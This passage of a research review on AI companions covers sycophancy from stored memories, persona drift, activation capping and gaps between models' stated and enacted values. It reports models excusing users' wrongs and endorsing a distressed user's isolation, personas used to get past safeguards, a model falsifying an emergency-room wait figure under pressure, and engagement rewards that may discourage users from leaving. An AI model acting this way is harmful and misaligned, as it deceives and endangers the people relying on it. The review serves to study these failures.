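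Other research supports the finding about memory. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared three memory systems with plain chat history in five models. The memory systems produced more sycophancy, and extracting memories from a conversation added substantially to it. *PersistBench* (2026) used prompts designed to get models to endorse a stored belief. Average failure rates ranged from about 93% on ideological subjects to 99% on financial ones, and switching memory off reduced them substantially. The rates would be lower in ordinary conversations, since few are designed to cause this failure.

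Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found a smaller effect across a broader set of models and messages. They wrote 3,298 messages for fictional users and had a grader check whether each user's claim deserved agreement, so that models weren't marked down for agreeing with true claims. Putting a user's profile directly before their message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. Adding earlier conversation also raised it, even when that conversation came from a different fictional user, so a conversation's personal tone may matter as well as its facts. Long analytical text slightly reduced it, unlike the impersonal chats in Jain and colleagues' study.

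These results are more worrying for companions than for most chatbots. An app that remembers a user through stored summaries uses the kind of context that had the largest effect in three of the five models above.

### When a model mirrors political views

Jain and colleagues also measured perspective sycophancy, in which a reply adopts the user's outlook without necessarily endorsing anything they said. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten subjects, such as immigration or taxes. Each student then compared two replies, one written with the student's conversations in the context and one without, and rated from 1 to 4 how similar each was to their own views.

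Adding the conversations made no significant difference on its own. The effect appeared only when the model could work out what the student believed. To test this, the researchers had each model guess the student's politics. Students rated the guess at least somewhat accurate 71% of the time for GPT-4.1 Mini and 45% for Claude. When the guess was very accurate, the explanations scored closer to the student's views than when the model made no guess, by about 0.4 points for Claude and about 0.24 for GPT-4.1 Mini.

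*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates two ways a model can become politically sycophantic. A user can state an opinion, which the model only has to repeat. If the user has revealed only an identity, the model must first infer what such a person would think, and that inference may be a stereotype.

A shift of less than half a point is modest, and the study did not test whether it changes anyone's beliefs. But it would be hard for a user to notice, because a model asked to explain one policy can please a conservative or a liberal by choosing which policy to explain, even if everything it says is true. A companion that someone talks to every night may also have far more evidence about their views than a homework helper does.

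### The same profile in different roles

*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) separates a model's tone from its willingness to disagree. Kelley and Riedl created 500 fictional people by randomly combining traits such as age, education, employment and personality, and had GPT-4o turn each combination into a short self-description. Nine models then answered questions with and without one of these descriptions. GPT-4o-mini compared the two replies and chose the one that was, for example, more emotionally validating. If the description had no effect, GPT-4o-mini should choose the personalized reply half the time.

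| The personalized reply was ... | Moral judgement | Personal advice | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| More validating | 64% | 66% | – |
| More hedged | 68% | 70% | – |
| More accepting of the user's framing | 51% | 27% | – |
| Quicker to hold the user responsible | 50% | – | – |
| More open to the user's position | – | – | 70% |

Accepting the framing means working within the user's assumptions. If Mara asks how to make Tom admit that he deleted her slides, accepting her framing would mean suggesting ways to get a confession, and challenging it would mean asking whether he deleted them. When giving personal advice, the models became warmer and more likely to challenge the user, but in debate they became more yielding.

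Kelley and Riedl suggest that a profile amplifies whatever role the model is playing. In human writing, an adviser may use knowledge of a client to question the client's account, while a friend may use it to keep the peace. Companions play both roles. In one evening, Mara may ask for advice about her job and then argue about whose fault the meeting was. A developer who tests only the advice could conclude that memory makes the companion more independent.

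The debate result may reflect a softer tone rather than a changed position, however, because the judge's instructions defined openness as more hedging, more questions and less confidence. Kelley and Riedl ran a better test in which two copies of the same Qwen model argued for ten rounds. Giving the defending copy a profile of its opponent did not significantly change how often it reversed its position. It reversed more often when the opponent argued from invented personal experience, describing family, feelings and what was at stake. People who confide in a companion tend to argue this way without being told to.

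Personal pleas also swayed the model when it was supposed to help someone reach a long-term goal and the user kept pressing for an easier option. Kelley and Riedl class this as a peer setting, but the prompt told the model to help a client, so pleas can apparently sway a model acting as an adviser too.

The firmness in personal advice is also hard to interpret. A model could challenge the user's framing by blaming the problem on a personality trait in the profile, and that would count as independence. But the traits were random and unrelated to the question, so the challenge could be wrong.

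### Do the two studies conflict?

Both studies used cases in which readers of the same Reddit forum had blamed the poster. Memory profiles made three of Jain and colleagues' models much more likely to excuse the user, but in Kelley and Riedl's study, profiles did not change how much responsibility any of the nine models assigned to the user.

The difference in scoring doesn't explain this. If a profile had made a model excuse the user 45 points more often, a judge comparing pairs of replies should have noticed. But the studies also differed in several other ways:

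- Jain and colleagues told the model to personalize its reply, while Kelley and Riedl gave no instructions about the profile.
- Jain and colleagues' profiles came from the students' own conversations. Kelley and Riedl's were lists of random traits turned into prose.
- Jain and colleagues allowed 75 words, which leaves little room for both sympathy and criticism. Kelley and Riedl allowed about 250.
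- The studies had no models in common.

The instruction to personalize is the most plausible cause, since it gives the model a reason to treat the profile as a guide to what the user wants. Running both kinds of profile with and without that instruction would test this. Until someone runs that test, the two results are compatible, and the safer conclusion is that the wording around a memory, which a developer can change in an afternoon, can matter as much as the memory itself.

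### Placing the Assistant among 275 roles

Comparisons of replies don't show what a conversation changes inside the model. Lu and colleagues studied this by working out where the Assistant lies among the other characters a model can play. They did this for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, in four steps:

1. With help from Claude, they listed 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and jester, and wrote five prompts for each.
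2. Each model answered 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per role. The questions were meant to bring out character, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work.
3. Another model discarded the replies that didn't fit the role. The researchers averaged the activations over the remaining ones to get a vector for each role.
4. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction that accounts for most of what is left, and so on.

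In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to sober professionals, such as reviewers and consultants. The default Assistant was almost at the professional end of this direction, but nearer the middle of the other main ones. The personas these models can play therefore seem to differ most in how assistant-like they are.

The Assistant Axis, which compares a model's average activations as itself with those in other roles, points in much the same direction as this main component. To place a reply on the axis, the researchers calculate its projection:

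p = ⟨h, v⟩

h is the reply's list of activations, v is the axis scaled to length 1, and the brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. A higher p means a more assistant-like reply.

Steering confirmed that the axis affects behaviour. When the researchers steered Qwen away from the Assistant and told it to be an economist, it said that it had been born in São Paulo. Without steering, it said that Alibaba had developed it. Stronger steering often made the models' writing mystical and poetic. In base models, steering towards the Assistant end produced more text in the voice of helpful people such as therapists and consultants, which fits the persona selection model.

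### Which conversations move a model

Lu and colleagues had frontier models play users in four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. They ran 100 conversations of each kind, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The tested models had no system prompt or assigned persona.

Only the therapy-like and philosophical conversations moved the models steadily out of the Assistant's usual range. This happened in all three models and with each of the three models that played the user.

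The user's most recent message had the most influence on where the model's next reply fell on the axis. Its content alone predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in that position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. So drift may be more a response to what the user has just said, in conversations where each message tends to be more intense than the last, than a gradual effect of the conversation's length. If so, a change of subject could partly undo it. In one test, after a prompt had given Qwen a criminal role, a series of ordinary practical questions brought it back into the Assistant's range. Qwen had consistently complied with earlier harmful requests, but it refused the next one in half of the attempts.

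### Drift and harmful replies

To measure how position on the axis relates to harmful answers, Lu and colleagues gave the models each of the 275 roles with ten harmless opening questions, recorded where the reply fell on the axis, and then asked harmful questions. The further a model was from the Assistant, the more often it gave a harmful answer, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. A model that has moved along the axis is not necessarily dangerous, because much of the remaining variation depends on which character it has become. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

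This experiment shifted the models by assigning them roles, not through emotional conversation. The evidence that drift in a therapy-like conversation leads to harm comes from a few case studies. In one, a simulated user in distress told Llama they were growing attached to it. Llama's first replies were cautious, but it later said it had never interacted with anyone like the user. The user then said they no longer wanted to talk to anyone else and wanted to leave the world behind. Llama endorsed this and did not treat the message as an emergency.

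Qwen behaved similarly with a user who was afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience. It promised to be with the user forever, supported the user's plan to withdraw from other people, and missed a possible reference to suicide. Its position on the axis fell slowly throughout the conversation. No single reply marked the change from sympathetic to harmful, so this kind of failure would be difficult to catch by checking messages one at a time.

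### Capping the drift

Lu and colleagues then tried to keep the models from moving too far, using a method they call activation capping. At certain layers, the method changes the activations according to this rule:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The number τ is the lowest position on the axis that the method allows. Suppose τ is 5. If a reply's position is 7, subtracting τ gives 2, and the minimum of 2 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. If the position is 2, subtracting τ gives −3, and the minimum of −3 and 0 is −3, so the rule adds 3v and brings the position up to 5. Ordinary steering would add the same amount in both cases. Despite the method's name, τ is a lower limit, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), which adapts the method to a different problem, calls this kind of limit a floor.

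The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of positions across their large collection of replies, close to the Assistant's average. They applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards by giving it a persona. It did not lower scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some rose slightly. When the researchers replayed the conversations with distressed users, the capped models still offered support but encouraged contact with other people. Llama also treated the suicidal remarks as signs of serious distress.

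The researchers measured no downside to this setting, which is encouraging, but they chose it because it did well on these same tests, and other settings gave worse trade-offs. Without capping, such prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so even after a 60% reduction, a quarter to a third of them might still work.

Capping could have a different drawback for a companion, because its users may want a character that is nothing like a consultant. In Gemma, "romantic" was among the five roles furthest from the Assistant on the main direction. A limit set at the Assistant's usual position might make a romantic companion safer by making it less like the character its user chose. Lu and colleagues did not test capping on a companion persona, so nobody knows whether a looser limit could prevent the harm and keep the character.

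### Long coding sessions

*ContextEcho* complicates the idea that practical work keeps a model close to its default. If that idea is right, a companion that also helps with work should be steadier than one used only for intimate talk. The researchers took a real coding session with 1,242 user turns and copied it at 12 points. In each copy, they told the model to set the coding aside and asked a brief, unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. They then discarded the copy so the question could not affect later measurements. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length.

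A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like a standard assistant. A model might say that it had no preferences after the filler, but answer "Python" after the coding session. In 17 of the 23 models, the score was at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the filler. Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell by 0.83 points, while Claude Opus 4.1's barely changed. In a September 2026 extension with newer models, Claude Opus 5 had the largest shift, at 1.2 points, and GPT-6 had almost none.

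The shift usually appeared early in a session and did not keep growing. Summarizing the conversation to save space, as coding tools do automatically, did not reliably reset it. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had similar effects, so the shift did not depend on the particular history.

Lu and colleagues measured activations while the models were helping with code, whereas *ContextEcho* measured how models answered personal questions afterwards, so the results don't directly contradict each other. A model could stay close to the Assistant persona while coding and still answer the next personal question less formally. In *ContextEcho*, steering activations along one axis did not reproduce the change in scores, so the two methods may measure different things.

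The size of the effect is also uncertain. Across 57 sessions, the main judge found an average shift of only 0.165 points, and the five judges the team compared disagreed even about its direction, though they agreed more on which models shifted most. The models still identified themselves as AI. There is also nothing wrong with having a favourite programming language, and many people would even prefer a companion that names one. So this is evidence of a change in manner, not of value drift.

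### What reminders can do

A developer without access to a model's activations can still change its context. *ContextEcho* added a short exchange reminding the model that it was an AI without preferences, followed by an example of a correctly formatted answer. Scores returned almost to the maximum in nearly all the models. But repeating the original instructions worked as well, and on some formatting tasks so did an unrelated exchange with the same structure, so the reminder may have worked mostly by interrupting the conversation.

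Companions more often need help keeping an assigned persona. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* tested this in 1,200 conversations, using four models that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models played students with ADHD telling a friend about their school day. Four judges repeatedly rated 18 symptoms, for a total score between 0 and 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 messages, half of them the student's. The persona description was still in the system prompt, unlike when the agent Paul reverted.

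| What the researchers added | Reduction in the rate of drift |
|---|---|
| A two-sentence reminder to follow the persona | 22–27% |
| The full persona description again | 35–38% |
| New instructions about the symptoms that had changed | 87% |

None of these methods stopped the drift completely, and the effect of a reminder faded quickly. When the researchers repeated the full description on a fixed schedule, the score held steady or rose slightly after each repetition, then fell by about five points between repetitions. Reminding the model only after the persona had visibly drifted worked no better overall than reminding it at fixed times.

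The 87% figure probably overstates the advantage of specific instructions. The researchers gave the judges' ratings for each of the 18 symptoms to the model that wrote the instructions, and used the same ratings to measure success. To use this method, a companion's developer would first need a comparably good measure of the traits that matter, and "kind but honest" is much harder to score than a list of symptoms.

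Reminders preserve bad personas as well as good ones. If an app repeats "completely loyal" before each of Mara's messages, it may keep the model from returning to a more even-handed default that would have helped her. Capping protects the developer's default but may override the user's choice. A developer has to decide which parts of the character should stay the same before choosing a method.

### From short experiments to months of use

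Simulated users make these experiments affordable and spare people in distress from talking to a model that might harm them. But *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found the simulators too cooperative, too uniform in style and lacking in realistic frustration. A real user might lose patience with a companion's flattery, or log off and phone a friend. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users were an especially poor substitute for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Both studies concerned practical tasks, so the errors could be larger or smaller in intimate conversation.

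A person inspected Lu and colleagues' transcripts to check that they seemed natural. That helps, but *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) points out that judging conversations one at a time can miss how simulated users differ from real ones as a group. Each simulated distressed user might seem believable even if real users rarely escalate so steadily.

When language models debated each other in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, they took on some of their partner's style, and some models had much more influence than others. Part of the drift in the therapy-like conversations could therefore come from the model playing the user. The drift appeared with three different models in that role, so the habits of any one of them can't explain it, but habits they share could.

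Researchers outside the companies need open-weight models to study activations. Experiments on these models can show that a mechanism exists and that changing it changes behaviour, but not how strong it is in a commercial product. None of the models in the Assistant Axis study used extended reasoning, for example. Behavioural results also vary too much between models to assume that a finding carries over. Memory profiles had a large effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro and no significant effect on GPT-5.1.

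The largest gap in these experiments is their short duration. Lu and colleagues' conversations ended after 15 turns, and Jain and colleagues' students used their chatbot for two weeks. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) followed users for four weeks, because earlier research suggested that non-linear patterns need at least that long to emerge. Even a much longer history would not be enough if researchers only added it to a model's context afterwards. Jain and colleagues' students never received the personal advice that the models generated from their conversations, so the advice could not affect what the students said next. With a real companion, Mara hears that she was right about Tom and returns the next day more certain of it, and the app may store her certainty as a fact about her.

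## Tests of whether a persona acts on the values it states

Mara's companion told her that it valued honesty above all, and later backed her false accusation against Tom. A single mismatch could be chance. To find out whether mismatches are systematic, researchers separately measure how a persona describes itself and how it acts, then check whether the description predicts the behavior. Some also examine the model's activations for signs of what it treats as true while it plays a character.

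### Self-descriptions and behaviour

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 models trained as assistants two questionnaires designed for people. The Big Five Inventory measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, and the Self-Regulation Questionnaire measures self-control. The models then did tasks adapted from psychology experiments:

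- **Risk-taking:** the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earned rewards and bad ones brought penalties.
- **Social bias:** it matched words such as "good" and "bad" to names associated with different social groups.
- **Honesty:** it answered factual questions, some about invented things, and rated its confidence twice. The researchers checked whether its confidence matched its accuracy and whether the two ratings agreed.
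- **Sycophancy:** it answered a moral dilemma with no correct answer, then answered again after a user gave the opposite opinion. Switching sides counted as sycophancy.

In people, traits predict behaviour on such tasks in known directions. In the models, only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

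Han and colleagues then assigned the models an agreeable persona or a self-regulated one, each worded in three ways. They used logistic regression to test how well a model's scores predicted whether it had been given the persona. The coefficient β is the change in the log-odds that it had when a score rises by one standard deviation, so a score that the persona barely affects has a β near zero.

| Persona | Score | β across the three wordings |
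|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | Self-reported agreeableness | 3.6 to 4.4 |
| Agreeable | Sycophancy | −0.05 to 0.32 |
| Self-regulated | Self-reported self-regulation | 2.2 to 2.9 |
| Self-regulated | Risk-taking | −0.14 to 0.20 |

A β of 4 means that a self-rating one standard deviation higher multiplies the odds that the model has the persona by about 55. The largest β for sycophancy multiplies the odds by only 1.4. This β was statistically significant, so the agreeable persona may have changed behavior somewhat, but far less than it changed questionnaire answers. The self-regulated persona also made models describe themselves as less agreeable and less open, which nobody had asked for.

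### Why a questionnaire follows the prompt more easily

Persona prompts and questionnaires use much the same vocabulary, so a model described in its prompt as kind and cooperative can answer a question about kindness by matching words. In a card game, there is no wording about kindness or self-control to match, so the model has to work out how its character would play. The rules of the game and the model's trained habits also affect the result.

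*The Story Shapes the Agent* (Wang, Lester and Srivastava, 2026) tested how far a persona carries over from one task to another. Three models, using ten personas, played three games that had the same structure and choices but different stories: a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a theft in a mansion. The story explained 5 to 31 times as much variation as the persona did in how often models read documents, talked to characters or ran tests. Personas carried over best when their descriptions named an available action. One that "prefers learning through conversation" led to more talking in every story, while a preference for high-level thinking had no consistent effect. When one persona that named an action was reworded to be more abstract but keep its psychological content, its consistency across stories fell by 95%.

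Personas can still change important decisions. Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Consistent but Biased*, simulated a hospital department discussing 20 published cases of spinal cord compression in the neck. Only the prompts for the chair and the deputy changed between versions. Without a persona, the chair chose to operate immediately in 57% of runs. Rules for an autocratic chair raised this to 93%, and rules for an avoidant one lowered it to 2%.

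When the prompts described only personality and motives, the personas kept 57% and 76% of these effects, which implies rates of about 78% and 15%. But the autocratic chair no longer ignored warning signs, and the avoidant chair no longer passed the decision to the patient's family.

These trait descriptions were more directly related to the decision than a general word like "agreeable". One described a chair who tends to stop weighing evidence after forming a view. A persona therefore seems to affect conduct more when its text bears directly on the choice. The model has to decide what "completely loyal" requires. If Mara instead wrote "never take a colleague's side against mine", her companion would not have to make that judgment. It would probably follow the instruction more consistently, and Tom would be worse off.

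### Were the tests badly matched?

The gap between stated traits and behaviour in *The Personality Illusion* could come from a poor match between the traits and the behaviours it tested. Even in people, the correlation between a broad trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds 0.2. An agreeable person, for example, may still hold firm on a moral dilemma.

Members of the same team tested this explanation in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). They asked 11 models about the specific behaviour they would then measure, such as whether the models intended to turn over cards carefully in this game. The table shows the correlations between the models' answers and their behaviour.

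| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Separate conversations, with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | No significant change |

Within one conversation, the average correlation between a model's answers and its actions was 0.40, similar to that between people's intentions and their actions. Broad personality traits predicted almost nothing on the same tasks. Better questions therefore close much of the gap between what a model says and what it does, but for sycophancy only while the answers remain in the model's context.

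The models described their sycophancy fairly consistently from one conversation to another, with a correlation of 0.59, but the correlation for their sycophantic behaviour was −0.02. Answering questions about social pressure seems to have affected how they then responded to it. Personas made the self-descriptions more consistent but no better at predicting behaviour. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clear overall link between self-descriptions and behaviour across conversations.

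On a fourth task, which measured implicit bias, models that reported a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers. This held in separate conversations too.

Two other studies, each of 25 models, matched questions to behaviour in different ways. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) derived its scenarios directly from questionnaire statements. All the models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, yet most tended to act impulsively in the scenarios. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) based its questionnaire on traits found in models instead of people. For a trait related to helpfulness, self-ratings correlated at 0.53 with model judges' scores but only 0.18 with human ratings of the same replies. A developer using only model judges could easily have concluded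 that the self-descriptions were accurate.

How closely a model's stated values match its choices also depends on which answers the test allows. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) reported that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked privacy 14th among their values when asked, but first in the choices they made. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) used the same dilemmas to test 24 models. When Llama 3.1 405B had to choose one of two values or actions every time, its stated and enacted rankings correlated at about 0.2. When it could answer "equal" or "it depends" to the abstract questions, the correlation rose to about 0.7, because this removed its weak preferences from the stated ranking. When the dilemmas allowed such answers too, many models' correlations fell close to zero or below, because too few firm choices remained.

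There is therefore no single figure for the gap between stated and enacted values. But a change of format can't explain why the link disappeared for sycophancy, because Kocielnik and colleagues used the same questions and task in both arrangements.

### Choosing against its own judgment

The strongest of these studies, *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), asked models about the same choice twice, once as an observer and once as the person who has to act, rather than giving them a personality questionnaire. Reblitz-Richardson fixed the design before writing any of the 248 scenarios.

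In one scenario, Dana works in a hospital office where the average emergency-room wait is 38 minutes. The hospital gets a bonus if the average is below 30, and the bonus pays for three jobs, including Dana's. When asked as an observer, the model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently answered that Dana should enter the true figure. When the prompt told it that it was Dana and asked for only the letter of an option, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts. In a version without the bonus or the threat to jobs, it entered the false figure at most half the time.

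In about one in five of the scenarios that passed the study's checks, this model usually took an action it had judged wrong. It did so more often than in matching scenarios without the pressure. The model could reason before judging but not before acting, which might explain some of the gap between its judgments and its actions. But the same was true in the matching scenarios, so it can't explain why the gap was larger under pressure.

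Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also had a gap. Tulu 3, which a different organization trained from the same base weights, had no detectable gap, and neither did Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B. Post-training therefore affects whether a model acts on its own judgment, and a developer could measure the gap before release.

When OLMo and Llama reasoned about the stakes before acting, their actions moved back towards their own judgments. But this reasoning also made OLMo more likely to follow a written rule when that would harm an absent person. If a companion treats Mara's phrase "completely loyal" as such a rule, reasoning before it acts could make it less fair to Tom.

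These models are small, and choosing a letter is a limited kind of action. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) found that the same model could show very different values in multiple-choice questions than in corresponding tasks it carried out as an agent.

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) studied written advice, which is closer to what a companion gives. For each dilemma, a model said which of ten values the advice should encourage or discourage, then wrote the advice. A judge model identified the values in the advice, and these were compared with the stated ones. GPT-4o scored 0.45, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random labels score about 0.30. When it reasoned before responding, its score fell to 0.42. Reasoning also lowered the scores of Llama and Qwen models but slightly raised Gemini's.

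This doesn't necessarily contradict Reblitz-Richardson's result. His models were deciding whether to break a particular norm, while good advice can serve several values. When models gave advice, their reasoning often included values that the final reply left out, and rewriting the finished advice improved the match more reliably than correcting the reasoning. A company that wants an honest companion should therefore check its replies, even if its reasoning looks principled.

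People's choices don't match their stated values very well either. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models and 47 people a standard values questionnaire and dilemmas from Reddit. The correlation between the values they stated and the values they acted on was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people.

### Does a model have values to diverge from?

A model has "enacted values", as defined here, if its replies consistently favour some things over others. Researchers can test for this without deciding whether the model cares about anything. They can therefore run the test even if a sceptic thinks that a system that follows prompts has only outputs that change with the wording, and no values for its conduct to diverge from.

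Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between tasks and then start the one they chose. The models had similar preferences, and more capable models made more coherent choices. The models strongly avoided questions whose honest answer the user would probably not want to hear. The estimated penalty was 310 Elo points, which means that, other things being equal, a model would choose such a question over a more comfortable one only about 14% of the time. A companion can't usually choose what its user asks, but it might steer the conversation away from such questions.

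Changes in context also have consistent effects. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compared ten models' answers to abstract questions with their choices in concrete conflicts. On average, 7.8 of the ten models moved in the same direction on a given value, compared with about 6.2 expected by chance. The models tended to give personal and relational values more weight in the concrete cases. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) also found that models from the same company generally shared priorities, as one would expect if training gives them lasting tendencies.

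The sceptic is right about some values, though. When Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers, models answered neutrally in 48% to 100% of abstract comparisons. If a model has no firm preference between two values, it makes little sense to say that its choice went against one of them. Prompts can also supply a value. When Huang and colleagues told models to act as someone who held a particular value, the models picked the matching action almost as often as when they only had to identify it. But those models chose from written options that each expressed a different value, while Mara's companion has to write its own responses.

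### What the model represents as true

A persona can also make false statements about the world. When a companion tells Mara that Tom deleted her slides, the model might represent this as true or only be saying what its character would say. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied this difference in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* by having models play historical figures, whose outdated beliefs are well known. A model playing Darwin, for instance, may say that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether.

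They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. They trained it on 800 true and 800 false statements to find a direction w that separates the two groups. For a new statement with activations h, the score is

s = (⟨w, h⟩ − m₀) / (m₁ − m₀)

where ⟨w, h⟩ measures how far the activations lie along that direction, and m₀ and m₁ are its averages for false and true statements. A typical false statement therefore scores 0 and a typical true one scores 1. The "lift" is the rise in a false statement's score after training. If the averages are −2 and 2, for example, moving a statement from −1.8 to −1.6 gives a lift of 0.05. Because training can change the direction that represents truth, the researchers trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model.

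They compared three kinds of training. Persona fine-tuning used 300 questions answered in character. Open character training starts from a written description of a character's voice and worldview, trains the model to prefer replies that fit it, and then trains it on the character's reflections about itself. The third was training that produced emergent misalignment. The researchers also put false claims in the model's mouth, challenged them, and asked questions whose answers depended on them. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

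| Training | Lift of false statements | Defended false claims when challenged | Reasoned from false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The fine-tuned model gave the persona's identity in 98% of answers to questions about who it was, but its representation of truth barely changed. It often withdrew a false claim while staying in character. It didn't retract everything that was challenged, though. When a claim was true and the historical figure would also have accepted it, the model defended it 65% of the time. System prompts also produced convincing personas with little change in the probe scores.

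Open character training changed what the model defended much more than it changed the probe's measurements. Emergent misalignment produced the largest increase, especially for statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities. The comparison isn't exact, because the misaligned model was tested on different false statements from the historical personas. But the misaligned model still showed a larger effect than a character-trained model given the same amount of training.

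The probe may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds. The outdated beliefs scored 0.43 after persona fine-tuning, only 0.05 more than before, so they had already scored well above a typical falsehood. Probe scores weakly predicted which claims a model would defend, with an average correlation of 0.21. The results also concern facts, so they don't show whether a model represents loyalty as more important than honesty.

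### When the default replaces the persona

In all these tests, the persona's instructions or training were still in place. Fraile Navarro's experiments with the agent Paul show what can happen when the instructions disappear but the conversation history remains.

To detect reversion, Fraile Navarro sent each agent the greeting from the original incident. A judge model from another family, which was not told whether the persona text was present, assessed whether the agent recognised its channel and whether it treated Paul as somebody else. A person who was also not told checked these judgements. The agents failed in 37 of 40 sessions. All ten agents with a single automated check-in before the greeting failed, and further check-ins did not make failure more likely. With the persona text in place, there were no failures in 46 earlier attempts, including an exact replay of the original conversation.

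Telling the agent that it was already talking to the user restored normal conversation in only 13 of the 37 failed sessions. Even then, the persona rarely returned. When Fraile Navarro asked recovered agents who was speaking, one of 18 answered as Paul, compared with all 17 that had kept the text. He decided to code answers by the name the agent gave as its own after the coders disagreed about replies that mentioned both Paul and Claude, but his original coding gave a similar split of none against 15. Agents that still spoke as Paul usually mentioned the underlying model too, so mentioning Claude was not itself a sign of reversion.

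The study didn't test whether the agent's values changed too. If Mara's companion reverted, it could stop following an instruction she depends on, such as never encouraging her to drink, while the conversation still seemed normal.

### What Mara can rely on

The evidence supports some of the things Mara's companion says about itself more than others. If she asks who is speaking and it gives the name she chose, its persona text is probably still in place. This was the most informative self-description in these studies, but it only reflects the model's instructions. Likewise, "I'm completely loyal to you" may do little more than repeat the trait she typed.

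A companion's statement that "I won't just agree with you" deserves the least trust, because such statements did not predict sycophancy in a later conversation. Asking for one could still help a little, since models' answers seemed to influence their behaviour while those answers stayed in the context. Mara would do better to treat the reply as a temporary reminder to her companion than as a fact about it.

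The companion's claim that "Honesty matters to me above all" is harder to judge. Self-reports about honesty held up best across conversations, but the researchers measured honesty by whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy on factual questions. That gives Mara some reason to take notice when her companion says it is unsure, though it is not evidence that the companion will tell her something unwelcome about her own mistake.

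Mara could also challenge a claim by asking, "Are you sure?" Suppose the companion says Tom deleted the slides, and she thinks there is an even chance that he did. Suppose also that it behaves like Sturgeon and colleagues' persona-tuned Llama, which defended 65% of true claims and 14% of false ones. She should then raise her estimate to 82% if the companion stands by the accusation and lower it to 29% if it backs down. But the misaligned version of Llama defended only 35% of true claims and 56% of false ones. If her companion behaves like that version and stands by the accusation, she should lower her estimate to 38%. She has no easy way of knowing which version her companion resembles.

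A better check adapts the earlier test of deleting the trait and the memories. She can start a new conversation without either, change the names, paste in the version history and ask who overwrote the file. If the answer differs from her companion's, she should trust the version history over both answers.

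## Reports from deployed systems

Mara can check her companion by comparing two conversations, while the company that runs it can compare millions. Several companies have publicly explained how a change to their chatbot altered its behaviour.

### Chai's reward for longer conversations

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company tuned its chatbot to hold users' attention. The model, GPT-J, is long obsolete, but few papers describe optimizing a companion for engagement so openly.

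Paying people to rate replies was slow and expensive, so the team took its labels from what users did next. In one version, a reply counted as engaging if the user then sent a set number of further messages, such as two. In another, it counted if the user didn't press the button for a different reply. The team trained a small reward model to predict these labels from the recent conversation. At each turn the chatbot wrote four candidate replies, and the app sent the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-N, left the chatbot's weights unchanged.

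The first label marks the last replies in every conversation as failures, no matter why the conversation ended. If a user says goodnight and the companion wishes her a good sleep, that reply gets the same label as one that bored her. A reward model that learned this label well could favour replies that make it harder for users to leave.

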